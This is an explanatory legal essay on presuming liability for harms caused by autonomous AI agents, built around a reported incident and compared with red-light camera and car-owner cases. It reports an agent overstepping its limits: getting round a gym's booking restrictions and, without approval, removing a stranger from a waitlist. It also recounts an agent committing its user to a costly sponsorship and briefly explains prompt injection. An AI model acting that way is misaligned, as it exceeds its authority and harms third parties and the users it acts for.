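# Rebuttable liability presumptions for harms caused by autonomous AI agents

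## Liability, the burden of proof and AI agents

Under a rebuttable liability presumption, once an injured person proves one fact, the court must treat a second, harder-to-prove fact as true unless the other side shows the contrary. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending messages, buying things or running code, without a person's approval of each step. Someone harmed by an agent can often show which account or service it acted through, but not who was careless or why the agent acted as it did. A presumption would make a specified party, such as the person who put the agent to work, liable for the harm unless that party could prove otherwise.

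The elements of such a rule come from ordinary civil litigation and long predate AI. A small incident at an Australian gym shows how they work together.

### The gym waitlist

ABC News reported on 10 August 2026 that an AI agent had removed a gym customer from a class waitlist to move its user up. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, gives a full account. A man whom the reports call Andrew was using OpenClaw, software that lets a language model run errands through websites, email and calendars, to book his morning workouts. The agent got around the gym's booking restrictions and reserved classes months ahead. Andrew then asked whether it could also move him up a waitlist. The booking system did not check whether the person cancelling a reservation had made it, so the agent was able to remove the customer in first place. It told Andrew, "I tested this with the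 person in waitlist position #1," and he had moved from fourth place to third. He asked the agent to put the customer back, but it could not.

Later accounts differ. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that the agent removed the other customer from the class itself, while Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that it removed a stranger from the waitlist. The waitlist version matches the agent's message and the notice that Australia's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), published the next day. According to ASD, the user had not explicitly approved the removal. PBS puts the advance bookings at several weeks rather than months. Many readers doubted the story because it rests largely on the word of Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products to other businesses.

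This example takes the reported facts as true and adds a hypothetical lawsuit. Suppose the removed customer sues in an American court, and the court accepts a lost place in a queue as damage. Suppose also that the gym's records show the cancellation came from an account in Andrew's name, and the customer knows nothing else.

### Who knows what, and who controls what

The developer is the company that builds the model or the agent software. In the gym case, the developers were Anthropic, whose Claude model Andrew was reportedly using, and the OpenClaw project, which the programmer Peter Steinberger created. The deployer is the person or organisation that puts an agent to work, and the account holder is the person in whose name the agent's account stands. Andrew was both. In a business, the two roles can easily fall to different parties, for instance when a firm runs an agent through an employee's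 or client's account. The gym and its software supplier also matter, since they left the flaw that the agent used.

Statutes do not always use these words in their everyday sense. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), the EU's AI Act calls the developer a "provider" and defines a deployer as someone who uses an AI system "under its authority". The definition excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes, so Andrew would not be a deployer under the Act, even though he put the agent to work.

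*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a technical proposal for tracing agents to their owners, describes how each party usually sees only part of what happened. The company that hosts the model sees the requests that reach the model, but not the software around it or the tools that the software operates. The deployer runs the agent and holds the account with the model company. The victim sees only the harmful behaviour. Andrew therefore had one account with the gym and another with the model company, and the removed customer could learn of the first but had no way to connect it to the second. It was also publicly unclear which model the agent used. Steinberger remarked that nobody had specified it, while the programmer Willison (2026) attributed the agent's message to Claude Opus 4.6.

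Control is divided just as widely. The developer decides what the model will refuse to do and which safeguards the agent software turns on by default. The deployer writes the instructions, grants access to accounts and chooses whether the agent must ask before acting. The gym decides what its booking system will accept. The removed customer controlled none of this. Only Andrew had the full record of the conversation with the agent, on his own machine or account.

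### Three grounds of liability

A court can hold a person liable for negligence if they cause harm by failing to take reasonable care. American judges often express this test using Judge Learned Hand's formula, B < PL. Under the formula, a person is negligent if they omit a precaution whose cost (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). *Operational Agency* (2026) applies the formula to AI developers and counts content filters and human oversight among the precautions.

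Suppose, for illustration, that the lost place was worth $20 and that an agent with no confirmation step would do something like this once in every hundred such errands. PL is then 20 cents. A ten-second confirmation costs about 8 cents to someone who values an hour at $30, so leaving it out was careless. If the agent would misbehave only once in a thousand errands, PL falls to 2 cents and leaving it out was reasonable. Whether the claim succeeds therefore depends on P, which the removed customer has no way to estimate. The developer has its test results, and the deployer has the history of the agent's earlier errands.

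Foreseeability adds a further difficulty. Negligence law generally asks whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm, but Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, points out that developers cannot predict a model's particular error and users cannot predict the particular steps an agent will take. Some scholars answer that courts need only ask whether failures of this general kind were foreseeable. Yao accepts that this test establishes a duty of care, but doubts that courts can use it to divide fault between user and developer.

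Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm whether or not it was careful. The most familiar form covers defective products, where the claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) notes that the EU applies this standard to AI products released from 9 December 2026. American law is less settled. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that under current law, judges who see AI as useful to society will probably not hold its makers strictly liable. Plaintiffs would then have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards.

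Vicarious liability makes one person liable for another's wrong, as an employer is for the wrongs of its employees. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* gives a policy reason for treating AI agents the same way. A company generally cannot escape liability by blaming a human employee's independent decisions, so if it could escape by blaming software, it would have a reason to replace the employee. The study's mock jurors assigned 15% of the fault to the AI system itself. Software has no money, so the deployer, the user or the victim has to bear that share. Vicarious liability requires a wrong, however, and whether an AI agent can commit one is disputed.

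### How a presumption moves the burden of proof

Whatever the ground of liability, the person who sues normally starts with two burdens. The burden of production is the duty to present enough evidence on a point for a reasonable jury to find for the party that bears it. A party that fails to meet this burden loses the point without the jury considering it. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the court that a fact is true, which in most civil cases means more likely true than not. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the party with this burden loses on that point. *Michigan Rule of Evidence 301, I Presume* gives the traditional reason for starting with the claimant, which is that whoever sues disturbs the existing order, and whoever alleges a fact should bear the consequences of failing to prove it.

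A presumption changes this starting position by linking two facts. The claimant proves the basic fact with ordinary evidence, and the other side may dispute it. If the claimant succeeds, the court must treat the presumed fact as true, even if it would not have reached that conclusion without the presumption. The other side may then bring evidence that the presumed fact is false. In the textbook example, proof that someone properly posted a letter (the basic fact) leads the court to presume that it arrived (the presumed fact), and the addressee may then try to show that it did not.

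In the gym case, the basic fact would be that the cancellation came from an account in Andrew's name, which the gym can prove from its server records. The presumed fact would be that Andrew failed to take reasonable care over his agent.

The commentary to North Dakota Courts' *Rule 301. Presumptions in a Civil Case Generally* lists probability, convenience at trial, access to evidence, and legal or social policy as reasons for creating a presumption. The presumption about letters rests on probability and access to evidence, since most letters arrive and a sender has great trouble proving that a particular one did. A presumption that Andrew was careless would have to rest mainly on access to evidence. An agent can cause harm even when its account holder is careful, and nobody has shown that most account holders whose agents cause harm were careless. That missing evidence matters because American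 constitutional law may require a rational connection between the basic fact and the presumed one.

### Inferences and conclusive rules

Lawyers use the word "presumption" loosely, and *Understanding Evidence* (2018), an American textbook, attributes much of the confusion in this area to imprecise terms. Two related legal devices have quite different effects.

A permitted inference allows a jury to draw a conclusion but does not require it to. The best-known example is res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". It lets a jury infer negligence from an accident alone if such accidents do not ordinarily happen without negligence and the defendant controlled the thing that did the damage. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, thinks courts could use this kind of reasoning in AI cases. She told Axios that if an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, a court may reasonably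 infer fault from the circumstances without access to the underlying data.

The removed customer would have more trouble using the doctrine. Steinberger told Information Age that the latest models from the top laboratories "will usually reject such kinds of behaviour", which suggests that something unusual went wrong. But the doctrine works best where one defendant controlled everything, and here Anthropic, OpenClaw, Andrew and the gym's software supplier each controlled part of the arrangement. Even if the judge let the inference go to the jury, the jury could decline to draw it, and Andrew could win without offering any evidence, which he could not do under a true presumption.

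At the other extreme, no evidence can rebut a so-called conclusive presumption. North Dakota Courts describes such presumptions as statements of substantive law, "not presumptions at all." A statute that conclusively presumed every account holder to be at fault for an agent's acts would in effect impose strict liability, so Andrew's proof that he had taken every available precaution would be irrelevant.

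### Rule 301 and the two theories

American lawyers have argued for more than a century about what happens to a presumption when the other side brings contrary evidence. The two main answers are named after the scholars James Bradley Thayer and Edmund Morgan.

In Thayer's view, a presumption shifts only the burden of production to the opposing party, and it disappears once that party produces enough evidence against the presumed fact. Lawyers call this the "bursting bubble" theory. Morgan thought a presumption should also shift the burden of persuasion, so that it holds unless the opposing party convinces the court that the presumed fact is probably false.

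Federal Rule of Evidence 301 governs presumptions in federal civil cases unless a federal statute or another rule provides otherwise. In the text published by U.S. Courts, the party facing the presumption "has the burden of producing evidence to rebut the presumption", but the burden of persuasion "remains on the party who had it originally". This is in substance Thayer's view, and the committee notes in Justia's *Rule 301* record describe how Congress reached it. The advisory committee that drafted the rules chose Morgan's view and rejected the bursting bubble because it gave presumptions too "slight and evanescent" an effect. The House agreed that Thayer's effect was too weak but found Morgan's too strong, and proposed that juries weigh the presumption itself as evidence. The Senate committee objected that this asked juries to treat as evidence facts of which they had no direct evidence,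 and pointed out that California had repealed a similar rule after "93 troublesome years". Congress adopted the Senate's version.

Modest evidence is enough to make a Rule 301 presumption disappear. According to *Federal Rule 301*, a chapter on the rule, courts ask only whether a reasonable jury could find from that evidence that the presumed fact is untrue. The chapter also notes that Congress may still write a Morgan presumption into a particular statute.

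For victims of AI agents, the federal choice may matter less than it seems, because most negligence claims arise under state law, and under Rule 302 state law then governs the presumption's effect even in federal court. States differ in their approach. North Dakota follows Morgan, while the comment to Minnesota Legislature's *Rule 301. Presumptions in General in Civil Actions and Proceedings* explains that Minnesota follows Thayer. According to The Evidence Code, a law firm's guide, Florida keeps both types, with one class of presumptions that affects the production of evidence and another that can shift the burden of persuasion.

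*Dick v. New York Life Insurance Co.* (1959), a life insurance case from North Dakota, shows how much the burden of proof can matter. The policyholder had died of a gunshot wound, and the policy covered accidents but not suicide. North Dakota law presumed that the death was an accident. The US Supreme Court applied the state's rule, so the insurer had to prove suicide rather than the family having to prove an accident.

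### The gym case under each rule

The table gives the outcome only on whether Andrew took reasonable care. The removed customer would still have to prove the rest of the claim.

| Evidence about Andrew's care | No presumption | Thayer | Morgan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the account name | Andrew wins | Customer wins | Customer wins |
| Andrew's own testimony that he was careful, and nothing more from the customer | Andrew wins | Andrew wins, unless the jury may infer carelessness from the account name and does | Customer wins, unless Andrew convinces the jury |
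| Evidence on both sides, evenly balanced | Andrew wins | Andrew wins | Customer wins |

If the only evidence is the account name, a customer without a presumption fails to meet the burden of production, because the name is weak evidence of how carefully the account's owner supervised an agent. Under either kind of presumption, Andrew has to produce evidence, and if he produces none, the judge decides the point against him.

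The two theories produce different results when the evidence is evenly balanced. Suppose Andrew shows that he told the agent to respect the gym's rules, the customer's expert testifies that such instructions are known to fail, and the jury finds the two sides equally convincing. Under Thayer's rule, Andrew's evidence ends the presumption, and the customer loses because the burden of persuasion was always his or hers. Under Morgan's rule, Andrew has the burden of persuasion, so he loses.

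Thayer's rule is weakest in the middle row. The drafting committee observed that under this rule a presumption vanishes once a party introduces sufficient contrary evidence, "even though not believed". Andrew's readers on Reddit took his story with "a huge grain of salt" because of his job. A jury might do the same, but that would not help the customer, because Andrew's testimony would already have removed the presumption. The customer could still ask the judge to tell the jury that it may infer carelessness from the basic fact, and Justia's notes confirm that Congress meant to allow this. But the basic fact must logically support the inference, and here the account name gives it very little support.

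### Ties, silences and records

Even Morgan's presumption looks slight when stated as arithmetic. Let *p* be the probability the jury assigns to carelessness after hearing all the evidence. Without a presumption, the customer wins if *p* is greater than one half, and Morgan's presumption adds only the case where *p* is exactly one half. It therefore makes no difference when a jury has heard good evidence and leans even slightly to one side.

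The burden of proof has its practical effect before the court rules, when the parties decide what evidence to bring. Suppose Andrew has a log of his conversation with the agent. If he would win by staying silent, he has no reason to volunteer it. Putting the burden of proof on him gives him a strong reason to produce whatever helps him, and a court may draw its own conclusions if he produces nothing.

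His log would contain evidence both for and against him. In his favour, he asked only whether the agent could move him up, and it removed the other customer without checking with him first. He then tried to reverse the removal and had the agent email the software provider about the flaw. Against him, the agent had reportedly got round the gym's booking restrictions before he gave it a second task in the same system. If he knew that, a jury could well find the second request careless. The log is the best evidence of whether he knew, and the removed customer does not have it. Yao makes such logs the main evidence in agent cases because they let a court find the point at which the agent went beyond the task its user had authorised.

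A presumption can still help American claimants, who can already demand documents from the other side through discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. Discovery costs more than a place in a gym class is worth, and it cannot recover a log that the deployer has deleted or never kept. Under a presumption, the deployer bears the consequences of the missing log. But when a presumption falls on a party that never had the records, it determines who pays without producing any evidence. For example, a model company that saw only the requests reaching its model could not say much about what Andrew had told OpenClaw to do or which permissions he had granted.

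### What a court can presume

So far the presumed fact has been Andrew's carelessness. Legislatures can presume other facts instead, and each relieves the claimant of proving a different part of the case.

If a command came from Andrew's account, a court might presume that he or an agent working for him sent it. That is likely to be correct, since people mostly use their own accounts. But a thief could have used his password, or the agent could have been subject to prompt injection, in which a third party plants text that an agent reads and obeys as if it were an instruction from its user. The presumption would not settle the question of care.

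A court might instead presume that the agent acted with authority, meaning within what its user had permitted. This presumption matters most for contracts and vicarious liability. Yao recounts the case of Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Under a presumption of authority, Heyneman would have to show that his instructions did not cover buying a sponsorship. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) expects courts to do much the same without a new statute, by treating an agent as the deployer's instrument and holding the deployer to orders within the agent's scope. That scope can be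 unclear, as it was when Andrew asked for a higher place in the queue without saying how the agent should get it.

The table covers the presumption of fault. This presumption requires the most from the defendant, who has to account for the choice of agent and for its instructions, permissions and supervision.

Even where fault is certain, the customer must also prove causation. Suppose Andrew was careless because he set no confirmation step. The customer must still show that this step would have prevented the removal, and Andrew, who wanted to move up, might have clicked "yes". The gym's missing authorisation check complicates causation further, because that check would have prevented the removal. A presumption of causation would spare the customer from having to prove what would have happened with a confirmation step, and would require Andrew to prove that his carelessness made no difference.

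A presumption of defect works against the developer. In a product case, the claimant must usually show that the product was less safe than it should have been, often by pointing to a safer design that the maker could reasonably have used. Steinberger's remark about the newest models would help the claimant because it suggests that a safer design already existed. But the claimant would need the developer's test results and technical documents to prove that the agent Andrew used was less safe than that design. A presumption would make the developer produce this evidence or lose on the question of defect.

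How much a presumption helps a claimant depends on the ground of liability. A presumption about who acted does little for a claimant who must still prove negligence, but it nearly decides the case if deployers are liable for their agents' acts regardless of care. A statute that merely presumed the deployer "responsible" would leave courts to work out which fact was presumed, and therefore what evidence would rebut it. For example, careful supervision may fully rebut a presumption of fault, but rebutting a presumption about who acted takes different evidence, such as proof of a stolen password.

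## Presuming that a car's owner ran the red light

For about two decades, American cities have defended a rule much like the one discussed here for AI agents. A traffic camera usually shows which car ran a red light but not who was driving, so under many traffic laws the registered owner is liable for the offence unless they identify someone else as the driver. Florida's law is a useful example because it sets out each step from photograph to penalty, and because a judge held part of it unconstitutional in March 2026.

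### The Florida procedure

The Florida legislature passed the law, section 316.0083 of the Florida Statutes, in 2010. Under the current text (Florida Senate, *Mark Wandall Traffic Safety Program*, 2025), the process starts with images of a car entering a junction on red. A contractor may review the images, but an enforcement officer must decide whether to issue a citation. WGCU (2018) reported that the Florida Supreme Court upheld this division of work in a case from the city of Aventura.

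The county or city must mail a notice to the registered owner within 30 days of the violation. The owner has 60 days to pay a $158 penalty, send in an affidavit or ask for a hearing, and may inspect the images first. An owner who does none of the three receives a formal traffic citation by certified mail. At a hearing, a local officer decides whether a violation occurred. The formal rules of evidence do not apply, and an owner who loses may owe up to $250 in costs on top of the penalty.

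The owner is liable for paying a citation unless he or she "can establish" one of five exemptions:

- the car was making way for an emergency vehicle or was part of a funeral procession;
- a police officer directed it through the junction;
- another person had "care, custody, or control" of it;
- an officer had already given the driver a citation for the same violation;
- the owner had died by the time the citation was issued.

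An owner who was not driving will usually need the third exemption. It requires an affidavit with the name, address and date of birth of the person who had the car, and that person's licence number if the owner knows it. If a thief had the car, the owner must attach the police report. Within 30 days of receiving the affidavit, the authority may send a new notice to the person named. It may also use the affidavit as evidence that this person had the car. The person named has the same choices the owner had, including paying $158 to end the matter.

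Renters did not always have that choice. Under the 2012 text, Fort Lauderdale sent the notice for a rented car to Dollar Rent A Car, which named June Dhar as the renter. Courthouse News reported that Dhar never had a chance to pay the $158 and that the system exposed renters to larger fines than owners. The county court dismissed Dhar's citation for violating due process and equal protection, and the Fourth District Court of Appeal agreed in *City of Fort Lauderdale v. Dhar*. The Florida Supreme Court affirmed that decision in *City of Fort Lauderdale v. June Dhar* (2016), in an opinion by Chief Justice Labarga. A person to whom an owner passes the blame, as Dhar was, needs the same opportunity to respond as the owner had.

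The third exemption is also usable only if the owner knows who had the car. An owner who can prove that she was abroad, but not which of three relatives took the car, cannot supply the details the affidavit requires. Drivers in Clay County raised this problem of shared cars in News4JAX's *A South Florida judge ruled against a red-light camera ticket law* (2026).

Section 316.0083 is unclear about which fact it presumes. Under one paragraph, the images raise a rebuttable presumption that the car was used to run the light. The paragraphs on notices describe the same images as "a rebuttable presumption against the owner of the vehicle". No paragraph expressly presumes that the owner was driving. The law may therefore make the owner liable simply for owning the car, with the exemptions as defences, or it may treat the owner as the driver until the owner proves otherwise. Courts have ruled differently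 on camera laws depending on which approach the law takes.

### The Broward County order

In early March 2026, Judge Steven DeLuca of the Broward County court dismissed a citation against Kayla Erin McFadden in a case reported as *Florida v. McFadden*. He read the statute as treating the owner as the driver. Mid Bay News' *This Bombshell Ruling Could End Red Light Cameras in Florida* quotes his conclusion that the statute "impermissibly shifts the burden of proof to the accused."

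Florida's traffic code requires the *driver* of a vehicle to obey traffic signals, so DeLuca reasoned that the government must prove who was driving. According to WFTV, his order treats red-light camera cases as "quasi-criminal", meaning that they are civil in name but impose punishment, so some of the protections of criminal law apply. He therefore required proof of the driver's identity beyond a reasonable doubt. A photograph of a number plate does not prove who was driving, and the statute makes up for the missing proof by requiring the owner to show that someone else had the car.

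In extracts that a reader posted in the online discussion *Florida judge rules red light camera tickets are unconstitutional*, DeLuca relies on *Hicks v. Feiock*, a 1988 US Supreme Court decision about contempt of court over unpaid child support. The Court held that the character of the penalty determines which protections apply, whatever the proceeding is called. DeLuca also objects to using the owner's affidavit as evidence against the person it names, because an affidavit is hearsay, a statement made outside the hearing.

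According to Mid Bay News, he also complains that camera violations generally add no points to a driver's licence, so a dangerous driver can keep paying fines without risking suspension. This is a fair objection to the policy, but it fits poorly with his other criticisms. A penalty that doesn't affect the licence looks more like a parking charge than a criminal sentence, which weakens the case for applying criminal rules of proof.

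DeLuca's order applies only to McFadden's citation. Gene Nichols, a defence attorney, told News4JAX that enforcement around Jacksonville would change only if a district court of appeal upheld the decision or a higher court issued a statewide ruling. McFadden's lawyer, Bret Lusskin, expected that any appeal would take about a year at the first level and would probably reach the Florida Supreme Court. No report of an appellate ruling had appeared by early December 2026.

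Officials elsewhere in Florida reacted in opposite ways. Okaloosa County cited the order when it banned the cameras on county roads, according to Get The Coast's *Okaloosa Commissioners ban red light, speed cameras on county roads*. Lindsay (2026) reported in *Orange County votes unanimously to keep red light cameras for 10 years* that Orange County's commissioners voted unanimously in June to keep theirs for another ten years. Lawyers in Kissimmee asked traffic courts for more time to see what the order would mean for their clients.

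Challenges to Florida's other cameras have had mixed results. *Lawsuits over school bus and school speed zone camera tickets face setbacks* (LaGrone, 2026) described dismissals and delays in August. *Judge allows Hillsborough school bus camera lawsuit to proceed* (LaGrone, 2026) reported that a judge let a Hillsborough County suit go ahead in November, but that suit concerns how officials handle drivers' appeals.

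DeLuca had once taken a different view. Claims Journal (2011) reported that he rejected several constitutional objections to red-light cameras, including a due process objection. He was also the trial judge in Dhar's case. His 2026 order is best read as one side of an unsettled argument, on which higher courts in other states had already disagreed.

### Why Chicago won and St Louis lost

Chicago's ordinance was harsher on owners than Florida's because it fined the owner $90 no matter who was driving. Owners could avoid the fine by showing that the car or its plates had been stolen or that they had sold the car, but not by proving that a friend was driving. A group of owners who said they had paid fines for other drivers' violations sued the city and lost in the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit.

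In *Pavreen Idris v. City of Chicago* (2009), Chief Judge Easterbrook found no fundamental right at stake in a $90 fine, so the city needed only a rational reason for charging the owner, and he found several. Cameras identify cars more reliably than they identify drivers. If owners could escape by blaming friends or children, the city would find it "essentially impossible" to prove them wrong. Owners who expect to pay will lend their cars more carefully, and they can ask the driver to pay them back. Easterbrook accepted that some owners have little control, such as a parent in California whose child drives the car in Chicago, but he left it to legislators to decide how many exceptions were worth their administrative cost.

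The Chicago ordinance survived because it made no presumption about who was driving. The driver's identity was not part of the violation, so the city had no burden of proving it that could be shifted to the owner.

St Louis's ordinance, unlike Chicago's, penalised the driver rather than the owner. Once the city proved who owned the car, the ordinance presumed that the owner had been driving. The Supreme Court of Missouri struck down the ordinance in *Tupper v. City of St. Louis* (2015), even though it let owners argue that someone else was driving, a defence that Chicago denied them.

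The judges first decided that criminal rather than civil rules governed the presumption. Missouri cities already had to prove ordinance violations beyond a reasonable doubt, under court rules that mirrored criminal procedure. The fine was $100, which the judges thought many people would not consider small, and a violation added two points to the owner's licence. An earlier Missouri case had upheld owner liability for illegal parking partly because the fine was small and did not affect the owner's licence.

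The city replied that its presumption shifted only the burden of production. But its notices told owners that the city might drop the case if they supplied "satisfactory evidence" that someone else had been driving. The judges took this to mean that owners had to convince the court, and so bore the burden of persuasion. Under the US Supreme Court's 1979 decision in *Sandstrom v. Montana*, the prosecution may not use a presumption to shift that burden to the defendant on an element of a crime.

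The Missouri judges did not decide whether a presumption that shifts only the burden of production would be valid in such a case. The difficulty they noted is that a judge can rule against a party that produces no evidence in a civil case, but cannot direct a guilty verdict against a criminal defendant who stays silent. They also pointed out that a city would not need the presumption if its cameras photographed the driver.

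Minneapolis also lost, but for a different reason. Its ordinance presumed that the owner was the driver and required the owner to prove otherwise. A memorandum from the Minnesota Courts contrasts this with the state's rule that a person charged with a petty misdemeanour is innocent until proven guilty beyond a reasonable doubt. Minnesota Lawyer (2007) reported that the opinion by Justice Hanson (2007) in *State v. Kuhlman* rested on a conflict with the state's traffic act, which requires uniform rules throughout Minnesota. Easterbrook also read the decision as one about Minnesota law. MPR News' *Supreme Court rules PhotoCop unconstitutional* (2007), however, presented it as a constitutional ruling, and the Missouri judges later cited it as one. If the decision rested on state law, it offers little support for the view that the US Constitution forbids a presumption against owners.

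The table sets out the features on which the decisions turned.

| Law | What made the owner liable | Fact that ownership was meant to prove | Civil or criminal rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, $90 | Owning the car | None | Civil | Upheld |
| St Louis, $100 and two points | Driving the car | That the owner drove | Criminal | Ordinance invalid, because the burden of persuasion moved |
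| Minneapolis, petty misdemeanour | Owning the car, unless someone else drove | That the owner drove | Criminal, under state law | Ordinance invalid, because it conflicted with state law |
| Moline Acres, $124 and two points | Permitting the speeding | That the owner gave permission to speed | Fails under either | Presumption invalid; ordinance unconstitutional on a separate ground, because the city collected payments outside the courts |
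| Florida, $158 | Disputed | Disputed | Criminal, according to DeLuca | One citation dismissed |

The comparison implies, awkwardly, that a legislature runs a greater constitutional risk if it lets owners avoid liability by naming the driver than if it holds them liable regardless, at least where the proceeding counts as punishment. A commenter in the online discussion of DeLuca's order described a California speed-camera pilot that avoids the problem by charging the owner a civil penalty, much like a parking ticket.

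### The test for civil presumptions

The Moline Acres case matters most for AI agents, because the court decided it using a test that also applies in civil litigation. Moline Acres, a Missouri city, made it an offence for owners to *permit* their cars to be driven above the speed limit. A camera recorded Charles Brennan's car at 56 mph in a 45 mph zone. The city's only evidence of permission was that Brennan owned the car, and it argued that ownership was enough to presume permission.

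In *City of Moline Acres v. Brennan* (2015), issued on the same day as the St Louis decision, the Supreme Court of Missouri rejected this presumption for every kind of proceeding. Even a civil presumption needs "some rational connection between the fact proved and the ultimate fact presumed". The judges were willing to assume such a connection between owning a car and whether its driver had permission to use it, but they found none between ownership and permission to break the speed limit. The flawed presumption alone would not have invalidated the ordinance, but the judges found the ordinance unconstitutional because it let the city collect payments for alleged violations outside the courts.

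The wording of the test comes from *Mobile, Jackson & Kansas City Railroad v. Turnipseed*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1910. Under a Mississippi statute, a railway was presumed negligent if a plaintiff proved that its moving train had injured someone. The Court upheld the statute. It saw a rational link between such injuries and negligence, and it read the presumption as requiring the railway only to produce some contrary evidence, as under Thayer's rule.

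In *Western & Atlantic Railroad v. Henderson* (1929), the Court struck down a similar presumption in Georgia. A train had hit a vehicle at a level crossing, and Georgia law presumed that the railway was negligent unless it showed that its staff had taken ordinary care. The Court objected that nobody could infer from the collision alone whether the railway, the driver, both or neither was at fault. It also objected that the jury could weigh the presumption itself as evidence against the railway's witnesses.

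Later decisions have deferred more to legislatures. In *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining Co.* (1976), the Court applied the *Turnipseed* test to a federal scheme that made coal companies pay benefits to miners with black lung disease. If a miner with the disease had worked in coal mines for at least ten years, the law presumed that mining had caused it, and the company could try to prove another cause. The Court upheld the presumption because the risk of disease rises with exposure to coal dust and Congress could choose a reasonable cut-off. In *Lavine v. Milne*, a welfare case from the same year, the Court said that outside criminal law, the choice of who bears the burden of persuasion does not normally raise a federal constitutional issue. The Court has not overruled *Henderson*, but after these cases a civil presumption is unlikely to fail just because it shifts the burden of persuasion,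 and is more open to challenge over the link between the proved fact and the presumed one.

In the gym case, the cancellation came from Andrew's account, so it is reasonable to presume that he or his agent sent it, just as we can presume that a car's driver had the owner's permission to use it. A presumption that Andrew *authorised* the removal of another customer looks much more like the one that failed in Moline Acres, because general permission to manage bookings does not imply permission to cancel a stranger's.

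A presumption that he was careless falls between the two. Suppose, with invented figures, that investigators traced 100 harmful acts by agents to named accounts. In 95 cases the account holder's own agent was responsible, and in 30 the account holder had been careless. Presuming that the account holder's agent was responsible would be right 95% of the time, but presuming carelessness would be right only 30% of the time. The presumption of carelessness would therefore fail the stricter test for criminal cases, under which the presumed fact must be more likely than not to follow from the proved one. It might still pass the civil test, because a 30% rate is enough to show some connection between the two facts. But Andrew could raise much the same objection as the railway in *Henderson*, that the developer, the gym's software supplier or nobody might have been at fault.

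A legislature could strengthen the link by requiring the claimant to prove more at the start. For example, it could presume carelessness only if the claimant showed that the deployer had let the agent cancel bookings without confirmation. It could also follow Chicago and make account holders liable regardless of fault, which would make a presumption of carelessness unnecessary. That would reduce the constitutional risk, but careful account holders would lose their defence.

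### Where the comparison with AI agents breaks down

The most obvious difference is that the removed customer would be asking for compensation, while the camera cases concern penalties paid to a government. The courts decided the St Louis and Broward cases under criminal rules that do not govern an ordinary suit for damages, so a court could accept all of DeLuca's reasoning and still uphold a presumption against Andrew. This would be different if a state fined deployers for what their agents did, particularly if the fines were large or could lead to a business losing its licence.

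Civil defendants therefore have less constitutional protection, though they may have much more to lose. A Florida owner who wrongly takes the blame at the first stage pays $158. The damage an agent can do has no fixed limit, so neither does the amount a defendant could wrongly have to pay. Small fixed penalties also make it practical to process violations in bulk. Longboat Key News' *With 66,984 Tickets and No Traffic Stop, Sarasota's Cameras Mailed $7 Million* (2026) counted 66,984 notices in Sarasota in one year, or 183 a day. Each notice rests on the same few facts, whereas claims about AI agents would differ in the harm, the instructions and the number of parties, so an exchange of forms would settle fewer of them.

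The camera system also depends on number plates. The state issues the plate and keeps the owner's name and address, so a clear photograph identifies the owner. The gym waitlist case comes close, because the booking system tied the cancellation to an account in Andrew's name. Many agents have no such link to a person. If an agent posts on an anonymous forum or writes from a disposable email address, the victim may be unable to trace it to a deployer. A presumption cannot help then, because the victim cannot prove the basic fact that triggers it. It would fall mainly on people whose agents use identifiable accounts, unless the law also required agents to carry identification.

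The Florida exemption is workable because a car's owner can usually name the driver. The authority then sends the driver a new notice, and the case continues against a person who can pay. Andrew could truthfully swear that his agent had control at the time, but the gym customer could not bring a claim against the agent. Andrew might name the developer, which would probably answer that he had chosen the task and granted the permissions. If the cause was prompt injection, Andrew might know that someone else was to blame without knowing who, like the owner who was abroad and does not know which relative took the car. Rules on rebuttal evidence would have to specify whether proof of an outside attack is enough or whether he must also identify the attacker.

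Even correctly identifying the person responsible settles less in an agent case. Once a court knows who drove through a red light, little remains to dispute, because the offence does not depend on whether the driver was careful. When an agent cancelled the booking, the court must still decide negligence and causation after it learns whose agent it was. Camera laws are therefore the best precedent for presuming who acted, but they provide almost no precedent for presuming that the person acted carelessly.

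Easterbrook's practical reasons for charging owners apply only partly to AI agents. Deployers who expect to pay for their agents' mistakes would have a reason to limit the agents' permissions, much as car owners would have a reason to be careful about who borrows their cars. But a deployer may be unable to foresee a particular error, whereas a car owner can judge a friend's driving from experience. The owner can also ask the friend to repay the $90 fine, while the deployer cannot recover anything from the software. Whether the deployer can recover from the developer depends on their contract and on product liability law.

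## Civil presumptions against car owners, internet subscribers and bank customers

A person harmed by an AI agent would usually want compensation, and civil courts have long dealt with claimants who can identify a car, an internet connection or an account but not the person who used it. New York courts presume that a car's driver had the owner's permission. German courts require internet subscribers to explain who else was using the connection. American payments law protects account holders by default, but they lose most of that protection if they give someone else their card or password.

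### Car owners and borrowed cars

At common law, a car owner was generally not liable for a borrower's bad driving unless the borrower was working for the owner or the owner had been careless in lending the car. Section 388 of New York's Vehicle and Traffic Law extends the owner's liability to the negligence of anyone driving with the owner's permission, "express or implied", whether or not the trip is related to the owner's business (New York State Senate, *Negligence in use or operation of vehicle attributable to owner*).

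The claimant therefore needs to show that the defendant owned the car, that the driver was negligent and that the driver had permission. Judges presume permission from ownership, although the section itself contains no such presumption.

Owners find this presumption hard to rebut. New York Appellate Digest's *Vehicle Owner's Uncontradicted Deposition Testimony Not Enough to Overcome Presumption* (2014) describes an appeals court holding that an owner had not rebutted the presumption, even though nobody contradicted her sworn testimony. Under Federal Rule 301, such testimony would probably have been enough to make the presumption disappear. New York courts require "substantial evidence" to rebut it. New York Appellate Digest's *Presumption Vehicle Was Operated with Owner's Consent Not Overcome* reports that they did so even where nobody knew who the driver was.

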